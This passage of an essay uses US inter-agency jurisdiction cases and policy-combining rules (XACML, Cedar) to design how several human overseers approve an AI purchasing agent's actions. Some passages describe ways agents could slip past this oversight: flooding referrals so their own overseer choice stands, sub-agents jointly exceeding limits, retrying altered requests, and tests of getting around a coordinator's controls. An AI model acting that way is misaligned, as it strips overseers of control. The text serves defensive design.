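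Asbestos regulation illustrates the second lesson. OSHA's statute excludes state and local government employees, although some states protect them through their own programmes. The EPA used its powers over chemicals to extend the protection of OSHA's asbestos standard to public employees the standard didn't cover.

In these arrangements, one agency adopted a workable standard that the other had already written, and each kept its own powers. The agencies therefore didn't have to agree about every factory, and firms had one set of requirements to follow. Finance, security and privacy could do the same with their standing rules. If security already requires outside access to expire after a month, privacy can adopt that limit for personal data.

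The relationship between the EPA and OSHA has since become more contentious. A 2016 law directed the EPA to examine the risks that commercial chemicals pose to workers. Bloomberg Government's *Debate Swirls Over Agency Oversight of Workplace Chemical Safety* (2026) describes the resulting lawsuits. The EPA limits workers' exposure to methylene chloride, a solvent, to 2 parts per million, while OSHA allows 25. Industry groups argue that the EPA should first have given OSHA the chance to set a stricter limit. Unions reply that the law lets the EPA decide whether to do that.

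Randy Rabinowitz, a lawyer for unions in some of these cases, argues that the two limits are not inconsistent, because a company that meets the stricter one also meets the other. That is correct for compliance, and the overlap also gives workers a backup when one agency falls behind. David Michaels, a former head of OSHA, said that the agency had issued only three exposure limits in 25 years, and that most of its roughly 500 limits dated from the 1960s or earlier. A draft bill would bar the EPA from issuing chemical rules inconsistent with another agency's, which would remove that backup if courts read "inconsistent" to include "stricter".

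Aagaard's six cases show that overlap can work, but not how often it does. Broader evidence is less favourable. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2026), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, used software to identify 100 topics in US federal rules and notices from 1994 to 2019, then estimated each firm's exposure to topics that several agencies regulate. According to their abstract, quoted in Free Market Alternative's *Rethinking regulatory fragmentation* (2025), such fragmentation raises firms' costs, lowers their productivity, profitability and growth, and makes small firms more likely to leave an industry. Inconsistency between agencies contributes more to these effects than duplication does.

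These are costs to firms, and the researchers would also have to count accidents and illnesses prevented to show that overlap is harmful on balance. But the result suggests that a company should worry more about incompatible conditions than about repeated reviews. If security requires the agent to delete its logs after a month and finance requires it to keep them for seven years, the agent cannot comply with both.

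### Two regulators and one trader

Overlap worked much worse when two agencies pursued Brian Hunter, a trader at the hedge fund Amaranth. Hunter traded natural gas futures, contracts to buy or sell gas at a fixed price on a later date. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) alleged that he sold large numbers of them in early 2006, during the short periods that set the contracts' official closing price. His sales made up 14.4% to 19.4% of market volume in those periods and pushed the price down, and he had arranged his other holdings to profit from the fall.

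The CFTC, which regulates futures, brought a case against Hunter on 25 July 2007. FERC, which regulates parts of the physical gas market, brought its own case the next day and eventually fined him $30 million. Hunter argued in court that FERC had no authority to fine him, and the CFTC joined the case on his side, even though it had also accused him of manipulation.

In *Brian Hunter v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Tatel, 2013), an appeals court rejected FERC's argument that its own authority and that of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) were exclusive only for the daily regulation of their respective markets, so that both could punish a scheme in one market that affected the other. The court reasoned that a statute gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over transactions in futures, and that manipulating futures prices involved such transactions. It added that FERC's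 reading would leave the CFTC's exclusive authority with little effect, since any agency that could punish manipulation of a commodity's price could also reach futures in that commodity.

FERC also relied on the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which had expanded its power to punish manipulation. The court found no clear sign that Congress meant to take away the CFTC's exclusive authority, and it refused to defer to either agency's view of how the statutes fit together. FERC lost its case in March 2013, more than five and a half years after the two agencies acted.

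Both agencies thought Hunter had broken the law, so their dispute was only about who could punish him. The EPA can set a stricter limit without taking anything from OSHA, but the CFTC would have lost its exclusive authority if FERC had won. That risk probably made cooperation harder. The ruling rested on the word "exclusive" in the statute, so it doesn't show that two regulators could never share the power to punish market manipulation.

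The 2005 Act required FERC and the CFTC to sign a memorandum on sharing information. They did, but Tatel found that it didn't show what Congress had intended. The Dodd-Frank Act then required them to negotiate procedures for resolving conflicts over jurisdiction. They finished three years late, and the resulting memoranda state that they aren't legally binding, according to Akin Gump's *FERC CFTC Memoranda of Understanding Finalized Three Years Late*. A company's departments could easily make the same mistake by agreeing to keep each other informed without agreeing on who decides.

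### Four answers to a request

Software engineers meet a version of this problem whenever several policies apply to the same request for access. XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, is a standard for writing such policies and combining their results. Each policy can give one of four answers:

- *Permit*: the policy applies and allows the request.
- *Deny*: the policy applies and forbids the request.
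- *Not applicable*: the policy doesn't cover the request.
- *Indeterminate*: the software can't work out the answer, for example because a fact is missing.

The last two answers are easy to confuse when people give them. The answer is "not applicable" if the privacy office replies that a request involves no personal data, and "indeterminate" if the only privacy officer is on holiday. An approval form that offers only "yes" and "no" can't record this difference, so someone may treat an absent officer as having no objection.

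A combining rule turns the policies' answers into one. XACML has several, including four that a company could use for its overseers.

Under **deny overrides**, the result is deny if any policy returns "deny". If none does, but an indeterminate policy might have returned "deny", the result is indeterminate even when another policy permits the request. Otherwise, a single "permit" is enough to allow the request.

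Under **permit overrides**, a request is permitted if any policy permits it, regardless of the other policies' results. If no policy permits it but an indeterminate policy might have, the result is indeterminate. Otherwise, the request is denied if any policy denies it.

Under the **first-applicable** method, the software checks the policies in a fixed order and returns the first answer other than "not applicable", so the order can matter more than the content of the policies.

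Under the **only one applicable** rule, the software counts the policies that apply. If exactly one applies, its answer is the result. If two or more apply, the result is indeterminate, even if they all agree. This directly tests for a partition, because the rule produces a decision only when |*J(a)*| = 1 and reports any overlap as an error.

If every policy is inapplicable, the result under all four rules is "not applicable", and the company's default rule for gaps takes over.

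XACML policies can also attach conditions, called obligations, to their answers. Security could permit the discount with an obligation to end the supplier's access after a month. But under "permit overrides", the software can stop as soon as it finds a permit. If it reads finance's policy first, it may never read security's, in which case it won't apply the one-month limit. A company that accepts conditional approvals therefore has to collect every answer before acting on any.

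Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, has a simpler rule with only two results, allow or deny. It allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it.

Cedar handles errors differently from XACML. It skips a policy that it can't evaluate and reports the error alongside its decision. Skipping a faulty permission is fairly safe because it can only lead to a refusal, but skipping a faulty prohibition can let through a request that someone meant to forbid. Cedar's tools can find many such faults before anyone uses the policies, but they can't detect a prohibition that the privacy office forgot to write.

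Both systems normally evaluate written policies in a fraction of a second, with no person involved. To use their rules for human decisions, the harness would record each overseer's answer as a fact and hold the action until the answers arrive or a deadline passes.

### Legal forms of the same rules

"Deny overrides" corresponds to a veto. The council of financial regulators, for instance, can veto the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rules, but they take effect if the council does nothing. Required consent is stricter because the action can't go ahead without approval. The same council can place a large financial company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision only if two-thirds of its voting members agree, including the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it. In Cedar, a company could require consent by forbidding any release of customer data unless the privacy office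 has recorded its approval.

The SEC and the CFTC can each bring a case without the other's agreement, which corresponds to "permit overrides" if the action in question is bringing a case. For the firm, the effect is closer to "deny overrides", since either agency can punish conduct that the other would tolerate. A company that says "either overseer can act" therefore has to specify whether "act" means approving the agent's actions or stopping them.

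OSHA's role as a residual overseer resembles "first applicable", because OSHA acts only if the other agency has not addressed the issue. Besides regulations, safety requirements in a maintenance manual that the aviation regulator has approved can keep OSHA from acting, according to OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*.

The Hunter case shows the weakness of "only one applicable". Congress wanted one regulator for futures, but two regulators each believed they had authority. The rule can reveal such a dispute but not settle it, so someone else has to decide which claim is valid.

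With a lead agency, one body takes charge after hearing from the others, as is common in American environmental reviews. When a project needs approval from several federal agencies, the lead agency supervises a shared study of the project's effects, while the others generally still make their own permit decisions. A lead overseer of AI agents would have more power, because that person would make the final decision about the shared action.

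A veto can also come with an override. The Endangered Species Act generally prevents federal agencies from carrying out projects that would wipe out a species, but Gersen describes a committee, known as the "God squad", that can grant exemptions with five of its seven votes. A company could similarly let a large majority of its senior managers override the privacy office. The office would then not have an absolute veto, but the manager who wants the deal would need other managers' support to overrule it.

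### The supplier's discount under each rule

Suppose the agent has persuaded the supplier to accept security's one-month limit, so finance and security both approve the discount. Privacy may refuse, fail to answer, or never receive the request because the description omits the customer records. In the last case, the harness treats privacy as having no claim. The table also assumes that the other overseers don't persuade a lead overseer.

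| Combining rule | Privacy refuses | Privacy doesn't answer | Request omits the customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | Refused | Undecided | Approved |
| Permit overrides | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| First applicable, finance first | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| First applicable, privacy first | Refused | Undecided | Approved |
| Only one applicable | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
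| Cedar | Refused | Approved | Approved |
| Every responsible office must consent | Refused | Refused | Approved |
| Finance leads | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Privacy leads | Refused | Undecided | Approved, with another office leading |

If the privacy office refuses, the customer records would probably be safest under "deny overrides" or required consent, because the company can't recover data that the supplier has already copied. "Permit overrides" suits actions that are easy to reverse, such as booking a meeting room. If the offices disagree mainly about how much risk a saving justifies, a lead overseer may work better than either override rule, because that person can weigh the saving against the risk instead of counting answers.

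When the privacy officer doesn't answer, "deny overrides" and Cedar give different results, although people often describe both as letting any prohibition win. Under "deny overrides", the result is undecided because the missing answer might have been a refusal. In Cedar, the missing answer creates no prohibition, so finance's permission is enough. The company also has to decide how to treat an undecided result. XACML allows the program that enforces decisions to refuse everything except a clear permit, or to allow everything except a clear denial. Under the second setting, an action could go ahead because the privacy officer was on holiday and didn't answer.

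When the request omits the customer records, almost every rule approves the deal. The exception is "only one applicable", which stops the deal because finance and security both still have authority over it, not because it involves customer records. Even a very cautious combining rule can't make up for a bad classification, since it uses only the answers of overseers who have been identified.

None of these rules produces a better deal. The privacy office might accept monthly sales totals with no customer details, and the supplier might offer most of the discount in return. Freeman and Rossi argue that coordination between agencies can preserve the benefits of shared authority while reducing conflicts between their policies. To support such coordination, a harness could send the privacy office's reasons back to the agent, let it negotiate a new offer, and submit that offer to all three offices.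 The company would still need a combining rule for deals the offices can't agree on.

### Overseers with no common superior

If a company's finance and privacy teams can't agree, the chief executive can decide. But nobody has that authority over both the company and its supplier. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) presents a protocol for agents that work for different *principals*, the people or organisations to whom the agents are accountable. When no principal has authority over the others' agents, a dispute has to be settled by agreement, by a policy the principals accepted beforehand, or by an arbiter they have chosen.

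The protocol works in several steps:

1. Each agent announces what it plans to do and which files, records or other resources it will touch.
2. A coordinator, which is a program that all the agents connect to, compares the announcements. If two plans overlap or contradict each other, it issues a conflict report that names the agents involved.
3. Each participant can mark the report as seen, accepted or disputed.
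4. A participant with the role of owner, or a designated arbiter, can settle the conflict. After someone escalates it, only the person who received the escalation or an arbiter can do so.
5. If nobody settles the conflict before a deadline, the coordinator freezes the contested resources and rejects new changes to them.

The coordinator checks that whoever settles a conflict has the authority to do so. An agent can't appoint itself arbiter and then approve its own plan, because the coordinator grants only the roles that the session's policy allows. Qian and colleagues wrote 66 tests of ways to get around such controls, such as leaving out an optional field to escape a freeze.

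They also tried the protocol with agents running on Claude, Anthropic's language model. In one trial, a security engineer's agent planned to fix a fault in two files, while a colleague's agent planned to reorganise the same files and a third. The coordinator reported the overlap before either agent changed anything, and both agents independently proposed doing the security fix first. In another trial, two agents disputed a conflict until one escalated it to an arbiter, also a Claude agent.

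Another trial compared three agents reviewing related software changes with and without the protocol. With it, the total time fell from 132 to 27 seconds, and the time agents spent waiting or redoing work fell from 69 to 3 seconds. These figures come from a single run. Much of the improvement came from letting the agents work at the same time, because the trial made them work one after another without the protocol. The trial doesn't show that people would settle disputes well or answer before the deadline.

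In the discount example, the company's agent would announce that it planned to accept the price and open the customer records, and the supplier's agent would announce that it planned to read them. If the company's privacy office disputed these plans, an arbiter both firms had accepted could decide. Without an arbiter, the dispute might end in a freeze. A freeze favours whoever prefers things as they are, which here would be the privacy office, because the supplier would not yet have access to the records.

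This holds only if the agents must wait for authorisation before making changes. MPAC also has a mode in which an agent makes a change first and reports it afterwards. In that mode, the supplier might already have access when the conflict appears, and a freeze could leave that access in place until someone decides. Qian and colleagues recommend advance authorisation for work between organisations.

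The coordinator finds overlaps by comparing the resources that the agents list. If both agents list only the price terms, it would not detect a conflict over customer records. Qian and colleagues also assume that the coordinator behaves properly, and acknowledge that they need stronger protection against participants who lie. The two firms would therefore have to agree on who runs the coordinator as well as who arbitrates. If the company joins as a single principal, its three offices must first agree on one position, because the supplier's agent cannot determine whether finance or privacy speaks for the company.

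## Assigning new kinds of action and moving responsibility later

A default rule determines what happens to an action that nobody oversees, and a combining rule settles disagreements about a shared action. But the same kind of action will probably come up again, so the company also needs to decide who should oversee it in future. If that choice turns out badly, someone has to reassign the responsibility, perhaps while an agent is halfway through a task. American regulators have long experience with such decisions, because manufacturers and exchanges keep inventing products that fall under the authority of two offices.

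### The FDA's test for mixed medical products

The FDA has separate centres for drugs, medical devices and biological products such as vaccines. A *combination product* includes at least two of these types of product. A drug-coated stent, for example, combines a device that holds an artery open with a drug that helps stop the artery narrowing again. Without a rule for such products, a manufacturer might need approval from two centres.

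Under the regulation, FDA's *Product Jurisdiction* (2021), one centre takes the lead. The agency chooses it by applying three tests in order:

1. **Primary mode of action.** The agency asks which component will contribute most to the product's intended therapeutic effect. The stent mainly works by holding the artery open, so the device centre leads.
2. **Similar questions.** If the agency can't answer that with reasonable certainty, it picks the centre that regulates other combination products with similar questions of safety and effectiveness.
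3. **Expertise.** If there are no such products, the agency picks the centre with the most expertise in the most significant of those questions.

Suppose a contact lens corrects short sight and also releases a drug for glaucoma, and neither effect is obviously the main one. If nobody has made a similar lens, the FDA chooses the lead centre based on expertise, so the drug centre would probably lead if the greatest danger is a wrong dose. The lead centre can still consult the others, and the FDA can require separate applications if it sees a need.

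A manufacturer who is unsure can send the FDA's Office of Combination Products a request of up to fifteen pages, which must include the manufacturer's recommendation. The office checks within five working days that the request is complete, and then has 60 days to decide. If it misses the deadline, the recommendation becomes the decision. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of products*, the FDA can then change that decision only with the manufacturer's consent or for public health reasons based on scientific evidence.

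This fallback determines only how the FDA will classify the product and which centre will review it. It doesn't approve the product.

### How many requests the FDA decides

The FDA returns most formal requests without deciding them. The figures below come from FDA Law Blog's *The RFD Process* (2025), published by a law firm, and from FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2024.

| Fiscal year | Requests received | Incomplete | Decided by year's end |
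|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 41 | 35 (85%) | 4 |
| 2023 | 66 | 54 (82%) | 7 |
| 2024 | 48 | 34 (71%) | 9 |

In fiscal 2024 the office made 11 decisions, including two on requests from the year before. It met its 60-day deadline every time, with a median of 60 days. But the 60 days begin only when the office accepts a request as complete, and the FDA acknowledges that many requests need several rounds before that happens. A manufacturer may wait much longer than 60 days for a decision that counts as on time.

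Manufacturers can also ask for an informal, non-binding answer. These requests have no page limit, and 60 days is only a target. In fiscal 2024 the office gave 39 such answers, 74% of them on time, with a median of 45 days. FDA Law Blog argues that mandatory deadlines with consequences make the agency prompt. The 2024 figures only partly support this, because the mandatory deadline seems to have prevented late answers without making the typical answer faster. The strict check for completeness may also explain part of the difference.

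An agency can make a decision on time and still make it poorly. The FDA classified Diphoterine, a skin wash made by Prevor, as a drug. A federal court set the decision aside because the agency hadn't given a reasoned basis for it. The FDA again classified the wash as a drug, and the court set that decision aside too.

### A financial product that was both a security and a future

The SEC regulates securities such as shares, and the CFTC regulates futures. In *Chicago Mercantile Exchange v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1989), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a product called an index participation, which had features of both.

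The buyer of an index participation paid cash for a contract whose value followed a basket of shares. Much like a share, the contract paid the equivalent of dividends, and the buyer could sell it on an exchange. The seller didn't have to own any shares and promised to pay the basket's value on a set date, much like the seller of a future. The SEC concentrated on what buyers received, and approved the product in April 1989. The CFTC argued that it alone had jurisdiction over the product, because it concentrated on what sellers promised.

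The court concluded that the product was "no less a future than it is a security". Congress had already given the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over anything that was both, unless it was an option on a security, so the CFTC won without having to show that it understood the product better. A priority rule like this gives a definite answer, but it can keep a useful product off the market. The SEC complained that the futures exchanges hadn't offered index participations themselves and could now block a competitor. The court replied that a product's usefulness doesn't change what kind of product it is.

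The court also refused to give jurisdiction over the product to whichever agency acted first. The SEC's lawyer had said that the CFTC could have approved index participations in 1987 but not in 1989, after the SEC had asserted jurisdiction. In the court's view, the product was either a future in both years or in neither. A company should be wary of giving authority over a category of actions to whichever overseer happens to answer the first request.

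### The procedure for novel derivatives

Since 2010, section 718 of the Dodd-Frank Act has given the two agencies a procedure for such products. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* sets out the steps:

1. An exchange that files a proposal for a mixed product can notify both agencies. If it notifies only one, that agency must inform the other within five business days of recognising that the product may be mixed.
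2. Within 21 days of the notice, either agency can ask the other for a ruling. The CFTC asks the SEC whether the product is a security, and the SEC asks the CFTC whether it is a future or a related option.
3. The agency that receives the question has 120 days to answer, with reasons.
4. The other agency then has 60 days to challenge the answer in a federal appeals court, which must hear the case quickly and defer to neither agency. The challenge suspends the ruling until the case is over.

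The procedure ensures that both agencies hear about the product, but each agency rules on its own category. A ruling that the product is a security doesn't show that it isn't also a future, since index participations were both. Congress relied on the court to correct a self-serving ruling.

The Act doesn't specify what happens if an agency misses the 120-day limit. Under the CFTC's rule, eCFR's *Staying of certification and tolling of review period pending jurisdictional determination*, a request for a ruling puts the CFTC's handling of the product on hold until someone issues a final order. The hold keeps the CFTC from acting on a product that may fall under another agency's jurisdiction, but it makes the applicant wait, whereas the FDA's fallback protects the applicant from delay. In 1989, by contrast, index participations traded for months while the court considered who should regulate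 them.

Disputes have continued since. In July 2023 an appeals court ruled against a 2020 SEC order on products based on the SPIKES index. According to Jones Day's *SEC Rebuked for Failing to Explain Why It Declined to Regulate* (2023), the SEC had failed to explain why it declined to regulate them. An office needs to give reasons for leaving a product to another office, just as it does for claiming one.

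### The division of crypto-assets

The dispute over crypto-assets is larger, and Congress has tried to settle it for the whole industry. The U.S. House's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025* (2025) would divide jurisdiction between the SEC and the CFTC according to an asset's nature and stage of development. Certifying that a blockchain system is "mature" would move its assets from the SEC to the CFTC.

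In July 2026 the split between the agencies was still politically central to the negotiations, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto Market Regulation Is Running Out of Time at the Finish Line* (2026). PYMNTS's *Senate Clarity Act Vote Tees Up Crypto Collision With Traditional Finance* (2026) reported that by mid-September the bill was heading for a procedural vote in the Senate, and the main fights were about crypto firms' involvement with banks. The bill was not yet law, so Congress had not settled the split.

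The maturity test is an interesting model for a company because it specifies in advance which event will move responsibility. A company could likewise assign a new kind of action to its residual overseer until security has written a policy and trained someone to apply it, and then hand it to security. But somebody must certify that the event has happened, and the people who want a different overseer will press for early certification.

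### Consultation, agreements and joint decisions

Freeman and Rossi describe looser tools that coordinate agencies without moving authority from one to another: duties to consult, written agreements and joint decisions.

A duty to consult may require an agency only to ask for another agency's opinion, or it may also require the agency to answer that opinion in writing or obtain consent. The U.S. Code's *Administration of the predominance test* requires the CFTC to consult the Federal Reserve about the nature of certain hybrid financial instruments and seek its concurrence. The Federal Reserve can challenge the result in court, which gives the CFTC a reason to take the advice seriously.

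FDA centres routinely consult each other. In fiscal 2024 they sent 1,162 requests for advice on combination products, including 704 from the drug centre to the device centre. An independent assessment in 2020 found the FDA's practices fundamentally sound but recommended improvements to efficiency and technology. The number of requests doesn't show how often advice changed a decision. But conditions there favour useful advice, because the lead centre needs knowledge it lacks and a coordinating office checks that requests are complete, reach the right recipient and leave enough time for an answer.

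Written agreements are easy to write and change. The FDA's centres use them to allocate familiar types of product, and manufacturers can rely on the guidance without making a formal request. The agreements aren't binding, but the Office of Combination Products can decide cases they don't cover.

The SEC and the CFTC had no such office when they tried to settle a dispute over options in the early 1980s. Their chairmen agreed on how to divide authority, but the Seventh Circuit held that agencies couldn't alter their jurisdiction by mutual agreement. Congress then enacted the agreement almost word for word. It covered only options, though, and the conflict soon resumed over index participations. Agreements therefore seem to work best when they cover familiar cases and someone is available to decide the others.

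Joint decisions require the most work. A leading example in Freeman and Rossi's work is the coordinated car standards that the EPA and the federal agency responsible for fuel economy issued in 2010, which let carmakers plan for compatible requirements. Both agencies had unusually strong reasons to agree, because the White House pushed for the deal and carmakers wanted to avoid conflicting federal and state rules. One agency can also end its part of a joint decision later. The EPA repealed its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles in February 2026, leaving the other agency's fuel economy powers in place.

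Congress often requires agencies to coordinate. In *Congress's Agency Coordination*, Shah (2018) collected many coordination statutes and found that most are mandatory and put favoured agencies in charge of organising the work. Shah also warns that these statutes may make it less clear who is accountable. A company that requires its finance team to consult its privacy team should therefore still record which team made the decision.

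### A referral procedure for an AI agent

When an action's domain is unclear, a *referral* sends it to whoever decides which overseer gets it. A company could combine the legal procedures into seven steps.

The first step is to detect doubt about who should oversee an action. The harness opens a referral if the record lists no overseer, if several claim the lead, or if one returns the request as belonging to someone else. The FDA's own centres also question assignments. In fiscal 2024, the agency's Office of Combination Products handled 70 internal requests for help with classification or assignment.

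**2. Hold or limit the action.** The harness blocks any step that would be hard to undo and lets the agent continue with harmless work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) proposes a similar approach to planning, where an agent first gets limited permission to explore and must ask separately for anything more.

**3. Referral.** The referral officer receives the gateway's record of the tool, data and recipient. The agent's description and its suggested overseer appear separately, so the officer can see where the agent's account differs from the record. Every overseer with a plausible claim gets a copy. If a fact is missing, the officer asks for it while the action stays on hold, instead of sending the whole request back as the FDA does.

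**4. The officer decides within a time limit.** The officer names a lead overseer and anyone the lead must consult. Naming them does not count as approving the action. If an offer expires in an hour, the officer might have 15 minutes to choose the overseer, which leaves 45 minutes to judge the offer.

**5. Recording the reasons.** Two or three sentences are enough if they state the deciding facts. "Privacy leads because an outsider would gain continuing access to customer records" is much more useful than "Privacy leads on supplier deals".

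**6. Apply the decision to later cases.** The officer adds the new description to *R*, the record that maps descriptions to overseers. The harness sends later actions with the same deciding facts straight to the assigned overseer. If one of those facts changes, the harness opens a new referral.

**7. Review.** An overseer can object to a new assignment immediately, and the officer reviews each one after a fixed number of cases. A dispute over a single request shouldn't have to wait for that review.

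The procedure needs to limit what counts as doubt. If every unfamiliar supplier triggered a referral, the officer would become a second approver for ordinary purchases. A new supplier alone is rarely a reason to change the overseer, but a new kind of data or a new recipient of data often is.

### The supplier's discount and the marketplace

Finance, security and privacy all have a claim to authority over Action 1, the discount in return for access to customer records. If the company already has a combining rule for such deals, the harness can apply it without a referral. If this is the first such deal and the company wants one lead overseer, the harness blocks acceptance but lets the agent ask the supplier to keep the offer open.

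The FDA's primary mode of action test would give finance the lead, because the deal's main purpose is a lower price. It would do the same for almost everything a purchasing agent does. The FDA can assign the lead by a product's main benefit because the lead centre has to examine the safety of the whole product and has a well-used way of getting advice. A finance department usually has no comparable duty to protect customer data.

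For AI agents, it makes more sense to start with who best understands the most serious harm an action could cause. Here that is the privacy team, which would lead the decision after consulting finance and security. If another supplier later wants the same access in return for faster delivery, that request also goes to privacy, although it involves no discount. If a supplier wants only last year's total sales, the reason for having privacy lead doesn't apply, and finance might decide alone.

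The record lists no overseer for Action 2, the marketplace enrolment, so the harness puts it on hold while the agent reads the marketplace's terms. Security can judge the risk of malicious instructions, but nobody specialises in the liability, and there is no similar earlier case.

The officer therefore gives the lead to the chief operating officer, the residual overseer, and requires consultation with security. The chief operating officer might approve a 30-day trial restricted to unpaid tasks that use no company data. If nearly all the trial's problems come from hostile instructions, the officer can later move routine marketplace tasks to security. Paid contracts would stay with the chief operating officer until someone else is ready to judge them.

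### Who should decide referrals

Letting the agent choose its overseer would defeat the purpose of the procedure. Having the competing overseers choose is better, but each may want to claim an attractive deal or avoid a troublesome one. Under Section 718, a court can correct this problem, but a company has no equivalent court for decisions it must make within an hour.

The FDA's arrangement is easier to copy. Its Office of Combination Products is part of the Office of the Commissioner, above the three centres that do the day-to-day reviewing. A company could appoint a referral officer who approves no agent actions and reports to someone above finance, security and privacy. The officer would need to recognise a privacy question but not to answer it. The company would also need a deputy for nights and holidays.

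A neutral office can still develop a habit of favouring one department. FDA Law Blog has long described the FDA's office as inclined to treat products as drugs, whereas most manufacturers who ask want their products treated as devices. In fiscal 2024, the office's informal answers directed 21 of 28 combination products to the drug centre. These figures don't prove bias, since most of those products may work mainly as drugs. But a company should report similar totals to its overseers, who would notice if one department received nearly everything.

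### When time runs out

A time limit like the FDA's, after which the applicant's recommendation stands if nobody has answered, would be much riskier if the applicant were an AI agent. The FDA received 48 formal requests in a year, and its centres then review the products at length. An agent could send that many requests in a few minutes, and the overseer it proposes might approve each one just as quickly.

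Suppose the referral officer can decide 40 requests a day and the agents send 60. If the time limit is applicant-friendly, so that the agent's proposal stands when time runs out, agents choose their own overseer for 20 requests a day, or one in three. Agents could then avoid the officer's review by adding to the officer's workload, and training may reinforce sending many referrals, or very long ones, if that helps agents finish tasks.

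The manufacturer also has to keep its chosen category for years, whereas an agent can propose a different overseer for every request. And an action may be irreversible by the time anyone notices the mistake.

When the officer misses the deadline, it is better to pass the referral to a named superior and count the miss against the referral office than to hold the action indefinitely, which would give the officer little reason to hurry. If the superior doesn't answer before the offer expires, the harness refuses the offer. This keeps some of the pressure that a deadline puts on the FDA without letting the agent benefit from delay. For cheap, reversible actions, the company can allow a limited trial instead.

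### Moving responsibility while the agent is working

*Reassignment* moves responsibility for a kind of action from one overseer to another. Suppose finance has been approving deals that give suppliers access to customer records, and the company gives that responsibility to privacy while the purchasing agent is negotiating several such deals. Changing the approver on record redirects new requests, but it doesn't settle what happens to the negotiations already under way.

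Zhou and Zhang point out that what the new overseer can still prevent depends on how far each operation has gone. Withdrawing a permission can stop a future step, but it doesn't cancel a request that another company's system has already received.

| State of the deal on Tuesday | What privacy can still do |
|---|---|
| The agent has approval but hasn't accepted the offer | Hold the acceptance and decide again |
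| The agent has sent its acceptance but received no reply | Block a second attempt and ask the supplier what happened |
| The supplier already has access | End the access, but not recover copied records |

An acceptance that gets no reply is the easiest case to mishandle. If the privacy team treats it as a failure, the agent may try again with slightly different terms and end up with two agreements. Services often prevent duplicates by giving every attempt at an operation the same identifier. Zhou and Zhang warn that this can fail with agents, because an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the request, splitting it up or using another tool. Until the supplier confirms what happened, the company should assume the deal may already exist.

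The purchasing agent may have handed parts of the work to sub-agents, which can continue after the purchasing agent's instructions change. Suppose finance allowed data-sharing deals with at most three suppliers, and the agent let two sub-agents make up to three deals each. Together they could make six deals without either exceeding its own limit. A shared count prevents this if each sub-agent has to reserve one of the three places before it acts. When finance hands responsibility to privacy, it has to pass on the count as well as the rule. If two places are already taken and the count restarts at zero, the company could end up with five deals.

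Stopping the purchasing agent may not stop a sub-agent that also works for someone else. In VERA, a system that Zhou and Zhang describe, a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authorisation remains. That is sensible if the marketing team has a legitimate use for the same sub-agent. But the privacy team then needs to know about marketing's authorisation before assuming that the sub-agent can no longer access the data.

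A token that finance authorised on Monday may still work on Wednesday, and it may allow more than finance approved. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to one person, but the system issues a credential that allows the agent to send mail without those limits. The mail service can check that credential correctly and still deliver the wrong document to the wrong person. The company can attach a version number to each grant of authority and have the gateway check it whenever an agent uses a credential. Moving the deals to privacy creates a new version, and the gateway then rejects tokens that rely on the old one.

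When oversight moves from finance to privacy, it seems best to let harmless work that finance approved finish and have privacy reconfirm any pending step that is hard to reverse. Cancelling everything finance approved could break commitments suppliers already rely on, but honouring all of it would let deals that finance was no longer trusted to judge continue for months. Completed deals can stand until their next renewal unless privacy finds a serious problem. Standing approvals, such as "accept any discount above 5%", should end at the handover because they would otherwise keep producing new deals based on finance's judgement.

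### How air traffic controllers hand over an aircraft

Air traffic control has a well-developed practice for transferring responsibility during a task that can't stop. The airspace is divided into sectors, each with its own controller or small team. In the usual American procedure, the controller who has the aircraft offers it to the next sector before it reaches the boundary, and the next controller has to accept it. The first controller resolves any conflict with other aircraft in the old sector and then tells the pilot to change radio frequency.

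The first controller can't transfer responsibility for the aircraft without the next controller's agreement. If the next sector is too busy, its controller can refuse the aircraft, and the first controller has to keep it out of that sector, perhaps by having it circle. While the aircraft remains in the old sector, the next controller generally can't turn it or change its altitude unless the two controllers have agreed on this.

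The equivalent rule for an AI agent is that finance remains responsible until privacy accepts the task. The harness should show both offices when responsibility transfers and accept approvals from only one of them at a time. Before the transfer, finance should resolve what it can, such as whether an unanswered offer went through. If nobody in privacy is available to accept, the agent pauses at a safe point and finance keeps the power to stop it.

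Privacy also has to understand what it is accepting. Gaube and colleagues note that a person needs enough awareness of the situation to take over safely from an AI system, and the same is surely true of taking over from another overseer. A useful handover note would list the agent's goal, pending operations, sub-agents, working credentials, remaining limits and the conditions that finance attached to its approvals.

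The comparison with aircraft has limits. An aircraft is in one place, and both controllers can usually see it on a display without relying on the first controller's judgment. The boundary between finance and privacy depends on how someone describes a deal, and the agent's sub-agents may be working on both sides of it. Controllers also practise handovers many times a day, while a company may reassign a kind of action only a few times a year. The company would benefit from rehearsing the handover with a harmless task before moving one that matters.

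### When to leave an assignment alone

Every reassignment costs something, even if the new overseer is better. The company has to revise policies, replace credentials and teach people where requests now go. Suppose this costs a one-off amount *K*, and the new overseer would save *d* on each of the next *n* requests. Moving the responsibility is worthwhile if

*n* × *d* > *K*.

If the move costs $3,000 and saves $15 per request, the company needs to expect more than 200 further requests to justify it. If the company is only 75% sure that the new overseer is better, and a mistake would cost $15 per request, the expected saving falls to $7.50 per request (0.75 × 15 − 0.25 × 15), and the company needs to expect more than 400 further requests.

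Preventing serious harm affects the result much more than administrative savings do. If the new overseer also reduces the chance of a $100,000 loss by 0.1 percentage points per request, the saving per request rises by $100. Even without the $15 saving, the move is worthwhile after 30 requests. These amounts are invented, but they suggest that a company should tolerate a slightly inconvenient assignment and quickly change a dangerous one.

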